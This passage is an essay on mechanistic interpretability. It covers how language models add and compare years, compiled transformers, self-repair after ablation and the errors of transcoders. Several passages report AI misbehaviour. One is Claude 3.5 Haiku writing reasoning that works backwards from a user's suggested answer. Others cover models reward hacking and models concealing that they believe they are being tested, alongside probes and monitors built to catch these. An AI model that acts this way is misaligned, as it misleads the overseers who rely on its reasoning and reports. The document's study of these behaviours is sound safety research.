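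Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that simple heuristics and compact general circuits often run in parallel in a language model. That is plausible for addition, so the question of which algorithm the model uses may have no single answer. But it is easy to say that any two rival accounts are both right, so researchers would have to measure how much each mechanism contributes to particular answers to support the claim.

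All three studies used models that usually treat a short number as one token. Others, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into digits that they must then combine, and the school method might suit them better. Larger models may also learn other methods. So we can't infer from these results how language models in general add.

### Networks whose program people wrote

Arguments about which algorithm a trained network runs are hard to settle, partly because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Compiled transformers avoid this problem. Tracr, a compiler published by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, takes a short program in a language called RASP and calculates the weights of a transformer that carries it out. A program might compute, for each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so researchers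 know which activations represent that variable before they run the network.

A compiled network easily meets the requirements that were hard to meet for rocks. The mapping exists before the run, it works for new inputs, and setting a variable in the network has the same effect as setting it in the program. Researchers can therefore use compiled networks to check whether an interpretability method finds an algorithm they know is there. A method that passes this test may still fail on trained networks, whose variables are seldom so separate. Knowing one correct program also does not rule out other programs that fit the same weights.

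The company Percepta built a transformer that executes programs it receives as text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the transformer's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that programmers can compile C and other languages into. The network described has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads per layer. To compute 3+5, it reads instructions to put 3 and 5 on a stack and add them. It then writes out 3, 5 and 8 step by step, outputs 8 and halts.

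A transformer cannot edit what it has already written, so Percepta's network keeps its memory in a growing record. To find the value stored at address i, an attention head compares i with every earlier address j using the score

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j equals i. For i = 3, the addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Other heads keep running totals, such as the depth of the stack, by averaging and multiplying by the position, the same trick that the parity network used to count 1s.

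These scores need only two numbers per head, so the software can find the best match without comparing every earlier token. Percepta reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and program runs lasting millions of steps. Running a compiled Sudoku solver, the network solved every puzzle in the benchmarks tried, including a famously hard one in under three minutes.

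The algorithm this network runs depends on both its weights and its prompt. The weights fix the interpreter, and the program in the prompt determines whether the network solves Sudokus or adds 3 and 5. An ordinary computer works the same way, and few people would deny that a laptop running a Sudoku solver carries out the solver's algorithm. Tzamos describes the network as learning its interpreter in one place and refers to machinery that compiles the weights in another. Either way, people chose the algorithm and could state in advance what each step should produce. The network therefore demonstrates what transformers can do, but it isn't evidence about what ordinary language models do when they reason.

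### Written steps as part of the computation

Percepta's network carries out its sequence of steps through the text it writes. Ordinary language models can do the same when they write out their reasoning before answering.

Within a forward pass, each layer uses only the output of earlier layers, even when it draws on earlier positions. So a result that appears in the top layer at one position can't return to the bottom layer through the model's internal vectors. It can return if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass takes as input.

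In GPT-3, each written token thus allows another 96 layers of work that depend on the previous result. But a choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, whereas a vector of 12,288 numbers in a 16-bit format takes up nearly 200,000 bits. A model may therefore have to write out a complicated intermediate result over many tokens.

Writing down intermediate states can change the algorithm a transformer uses for parity. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write each state as they went, with attention biased towards recent tokens. These transformers stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s, where the shortcuts had failed. If each new state depends on the last written state and the next input, changing a written 0 to a 1 flips every later state. A transformer that writes its steps can therefore implement the parity automaton,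 whereas the one-layer shortcut only reproduces the automaton's answers. Writing the steps also makes it possible to track five shuffled objects through a sequence of any length, because the number of sequential steps grows with the text.

Physically, the written tokens are patterns of charge in the computer's memory, as much a part of its state as the activations are. The vectors that the software keeps from earlier positions add no further information, since it could recompute them from the text and the weights. The whole loop of network, text and token-picking software is therefore the system that runs the longer algorithm, and it exists only over many forward passes.

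The words a network writes may not describe the steps that produce its answer. In Percepta's network, a later step can read both a token and the values the network computed while choosing it. To find out which the addition step uses in the record for 3+5, one has to change the written 5 to a 6. The network will write 9 if the step reads the token, but still write 8 if it reads a value computed one position earlier.

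Anthropic's researchers found a more troubling case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, and when the researchers suppressed the features for this division, 0.8 became less likely. When they changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning led to the new one. For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the trace showed the model working from the square root of 64, and the answer stayed at 0.8 whatever the user suggested.

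## What a claim about a model's internal mechanism has to establish

Anthropic's researchers changed the suggested answer and saw Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning change with it, so they could say that the model had worked backwards from that answer. Most claims that a model "computes X here" are also claims about causes, but that wording doesn't specify which causes. Every theory of implementation has allowed such claims to be true too easily in some way, and researchers can guard against most of these problems by being more specific.

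### What to specify

Someone who claims to have found an algorithm inside a model should specify six things:

1. the level: the chips, one forward pass of the network, or the whole loop in which the model reads its own written text
2. the algorithm's variables, the values they can take, and the activations that hold them
3. the maps from activations to variables that the search may use, chosen before the search begins
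4. the inputs and the interventions that the claim covers
5. how much the algorithm leaves unexplained, both in the network's behaviour and in the information that the chosen activations carry
6. the evidence that the network uses those activations to produce its answer

Here is an example of a full claim about addition, with invented numbers. In one forward pass, on sums of two numbers below 100, two coordinates of the vector at the last token after layer 15 hold the carry. Researchers found these coordinates by fitting a rotation to other sums. When they swap the coordinates between sums that differ in the carry, in 93% of cases the model gives the answer that the school method predicts, compared with 4% when they swap two random coordinates. Besides the carry, the original two coordinates contain 0.3 bits of information about the digits.

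It is easy to apply an explanation at the wrong level, because people interact with a software system that includes more than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a language model from the system around it, which may call tools or other models. An explanation of the model may not explain what the system does.

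Papers can also be unclear about variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Iwan Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. A claim about a "carry feature" should say which activations are meant and what they stand for, since a researcher could be right about one and wrong about the other.

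Restricting the maps, for instance to linear or simple ones, keeps the claim from being true of every network that gives the right answers. Evidence of use has to come from the network's behaviour, because the weights can be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe large weights between features that are never active together on real text, so someone who read the weights like a program would see a connection that does nothing. The researchers had earlier found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

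Nothing in the list requires the mechanism to have a function or a meaning. But anyone who says the model carried *wrongly* also has to say what it was supposed to do and why.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how the 12-layer model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to continue with two digits, and it favours numbers above 32. They identified a circuit that produces this output and worked out what each component does. The last feed-forward layers raise the probability of end years later than the start year. Related tasks activate the same circuit.

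The interpretability company Goodfire later studied this task using a cross-layer transcoder, the tool that Ameisen and colleagues had used on Claude. It approximates the feed-forward layers with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder with 49,152 features per layer, trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers traced a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and picked the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 prompts with other start years to see what these features did.

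Some features seem to favour later years, much as the neurons in the original study did, but others behave strangely. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 supports end years above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it supports 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affects the answer only when the start year is 11. A third favours even end years after odd start years, and also responds to phrases like "pros and cons".

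In ordinary text, the first of these features is most active just before the larger years in a series, and Goodfire could not say why it looked so insensitive to the start year here. The researchers suspected that the trouble came from measuring each feature in isolation. Their formula supports this. It makes a feature's contribution to the score of end year z, after start year y,

a(y) · p(z)

where a(y) is the feature's activation and p(z) is a fixed profile of the end years it favours. A different start year can strengthen or weaken the whole profile, but it can't move the point where the profile changes from negative to positive. So no single feature can compare two years. The same is true of GPT-2's own neurons, since each adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation.

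Many features can together compare two years, even if each follows a fixed rule. Suppose a network had 99 features, numbered 1 to 99, and feature k became active when the start year was k or later, taking one point off every end year up to k. With a start year of 32, the end year 30 would lose three points, from features 30, 31 and 32, while 33 would lose none. The total would always favour end years after the start year. Both "comparing years" and "applying 99 heuristics" would accurately describe this network.

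The two studies give different answers to the six points:

| To specify | Hanna and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One forward pass | One forward pass, with a stand-in for the feed-forward layers |
| Variables | Start year, end years, a role for each component | Features that the researchers selected and named |
| Maps | The network's own components | Features learned from web text |
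| Inputs and interventions | One sentence pattern and related tasks, with interventions | One prompt to choose features and about 100 to study them, with no interventions reported |
| Left unexplained | Whatever the rest of the network contributes | The transcoder's errors as well |
| Evidence of use | Effects of the interventions | Estimated contributions to the scores |

The original study is strong on maps and on use, because Hanna and colleagues worked with the network's own parts and changed them. It is weaker on variables, because the claim that the last layers favour later years describes what those layers achieve, and several algorithms could achieve it.

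"Greater-than" is also a coarse description of the output. Goodfire's even-number feature ranked sixth of 146 in its influence on the answer 20, and another feature favours multiples of five. These features help determine which later year the model picks, even if they seem irrelevant to whether the war ends after it begins. A claim about the model's full list of probabilities would have to include them.

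Goodfire's results show that a newer tool finds relevant features with little manual work. They don't show that GPT-2 itself uses those features, so they don't overturn the original circuit. The researchers add that choosing features from many prompts might have given clearer results.

### When the network makes up for a missing part

The obvious way to test whether a network uses a part is to remove it, which is called ablation. Researchers either set the part's output to zero or replace it with the part's output on unrelated text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that this can mislead. When one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, was ablated, a later attention layer changed its behaviour to compensate. The paper also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained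 without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so rewards having a backup.

Suppose that in an ordinary run a layer directly adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, but removing the layer lowers the score by only 1 point because later layers make up the other 3. Someone who looked only at the change in the final score would conclude that the layer hardly mattered.

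Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text instead of one narrow task. The rest of the model usually compensated for only part of the loss, and the amount varied a great deal between prompts. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the answer had more support than before the head was removed.

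One cause they found is a change of scale, which involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Say a head contributes 1 to an answer, everything else contributes 6, and the divisor is 10. The score is 7/10, or 0.70. Removing the head would lower the score to 0.60 if the divisor stayed at 10. But removing it also shrinks the vector, so the divisor might fall to 9. The score would then be 6/9, or about 0.67, so the change of scale would offset two thirds of the expected loss.

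The other cause is a small set of neurons that Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure neurons. Roughly, later neurons partly cancel what a head has written, and they cancel less when the head is removed. Why training produces this is unclear. Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, citing evidence for the idea that each layer improves a running guess at the next token. If so, later layers would correct a gap whatever caused it.

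Redundancy can look like repair. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so several readable paths led to the same answer. It is redundancy if the paths were all active before one was removed, and repair if a later part changes its activity only after the removal. Researchers can tell which it is by recording the activity of the later parts before and after the removal.

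Self-repair is a good reason for a claim about a mechanism to specify which interventions it covers. A proposed algorithm with no backup can correctly predict what happens when researchers exchange a variable's value between two ordinary inputs, and still wrongly predict what happens when they delete it. The wrong prediction doesn't contradict a claim that covers only exchanges. But a claim that some part is unnecessary also needs a measurement of that part's direct contribution.

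### What a more readable replacement leaves out

Goodfire's transcoder raises a different problem, because its features only approximate the layers they stand in for. For each feed-forward layer, on each input,

true output = sum of the features' contributions + error

A researcher can drop the error and run the network on features alone. Goodfire's best transcoder reached 59% token accuracy. If Goodfire measured this as Ameisen and colleagues did, the network built from features picked the same top token as GPT-2 only 59% of the time.

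The researcher can instead keep the error, fixed at the value it had on the prompt under study. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features explain anything, because the fixed error guarantees the match. Researchers' diagrams of such a replacement show the errors as separate nodes. When a large share of the influence on the answer runs through those nodes, that share of the mechanism is unknown.

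The errors can be more serious than they look. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a vector from features in a similar way. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best then available at a single layer usually made a model predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought papers often hid this by reporting errors on a scale where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do accurately, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

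Some researchers now want to avoid the replacement altogether. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's own neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Their coauthor Cammarata goes further in a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and proposes as a working hypothesis that most apparently tangled neurons resulted from ordinary, fixable problems. In an older image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the last layer's neurons. After later improvements in architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them.

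Using the real neurons removes the reconstruction error but still leaves something unexplained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that in work that did this, deleting the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. That is impressive as an average, but the loss could still rise much more on rare inputs. Those may be the inputs that matter, since, as the post also recalls, people took up interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

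### Whether there is a mechanism to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the model and not the surrounding system, refers to real entities in the model, traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and could turn out to be false. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate states closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs.

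A stored table of sums could be behaviourally faithful to a network that adds by carrying digits, since it can give the same outputs, but it would not be explanatorily faithful, since it doesn't reach them by the same steps. This distinction is sound, but it depends on what counts as a close match between an explanation's steps and the network's internal states. If any mapping between them were allowed, a match would establish nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. That is harder to accept because Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that both passed every intervention in one small network.

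Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide up a network. They compare this to biology, where researchers study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one. In their view, researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and philosophers should help with such questions. They also defend the study of behaviour, because odd failures in unusual cases can indicate a particular algorithm.

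These positions are closer than they sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that we can interpret a network only to some chosen degree of precision. Once a claim's variables and maps are fixed, it can be true or false even if another way of dividing the same network supports a different true claim. The six requirements depend on claims being true or false in this sense, but not on there being only one correct way to divide the network.

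A deeper doubt is whether networks contain stable mechanisms that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field depends on a conjecture that humans can understand the general algorithms networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Hendrycks and Hiscott accuse the field of reductionism, and Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic explanation can be at a high level. That answers the charge that the field explains networks at too low a level, but it doesn't show that a stable, understandable mechanism exists at any level.

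Even sympathetic researchers are unsure what counts as a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to explain how training selects some circuits over others, but came to think that the harder problem was saying where one circuit ends and another begins. The evidence so far supports neither dismissing circuits nor assuming that they explain models in general. The greater-than circuit responds predictably to interventions, but it performs one narrow task in a small, old model.

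### Uses that need less than an implementation claim

The large laboratories have been moving away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

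Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. This proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more.

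Monitoring is the clearest example of a use that requires less evidence. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating on a task. For monitoring, the signal a probe reads only has to accompany cheating reliably, with few false alarms, on the inputs the model will receive. An operator doesn't have to establish that the model uses the signal to cheat, or that it "knows" anything. Evidence that the model uses the signal would still be valuable, because further training could erase a signal that plays no part in the cheating without stopping the cheating.

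Tools that put activations into words also don't establish an implementation claim. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The researchers rightly treated the descriptions as leads and checked these cases with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

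Prediction and control also don't require a full account of the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, control and prediction as separate applications. A method for forecasting when a model will fail needs only a record of accurate forecasts on new inputs. Someone who steers a model by adding a vector to its activations needs to know how the vector affects the output, including any side effects, but not which variable it represents.

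Investigating an incident requires more evidence. According to Lindsey, investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Investigators therefore need evidence that the model used the suspected activations, but only in the run they are investigating. They can suppress those activations, replay the run and see whether the model still acts the same way.

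A guarantee that a model will *never* act in some way needs the strongest support, because it covers every input. It requires a limit on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, and a replacement model whose output differs from the original's on two tokens in five is far too inaccurate to provide one.
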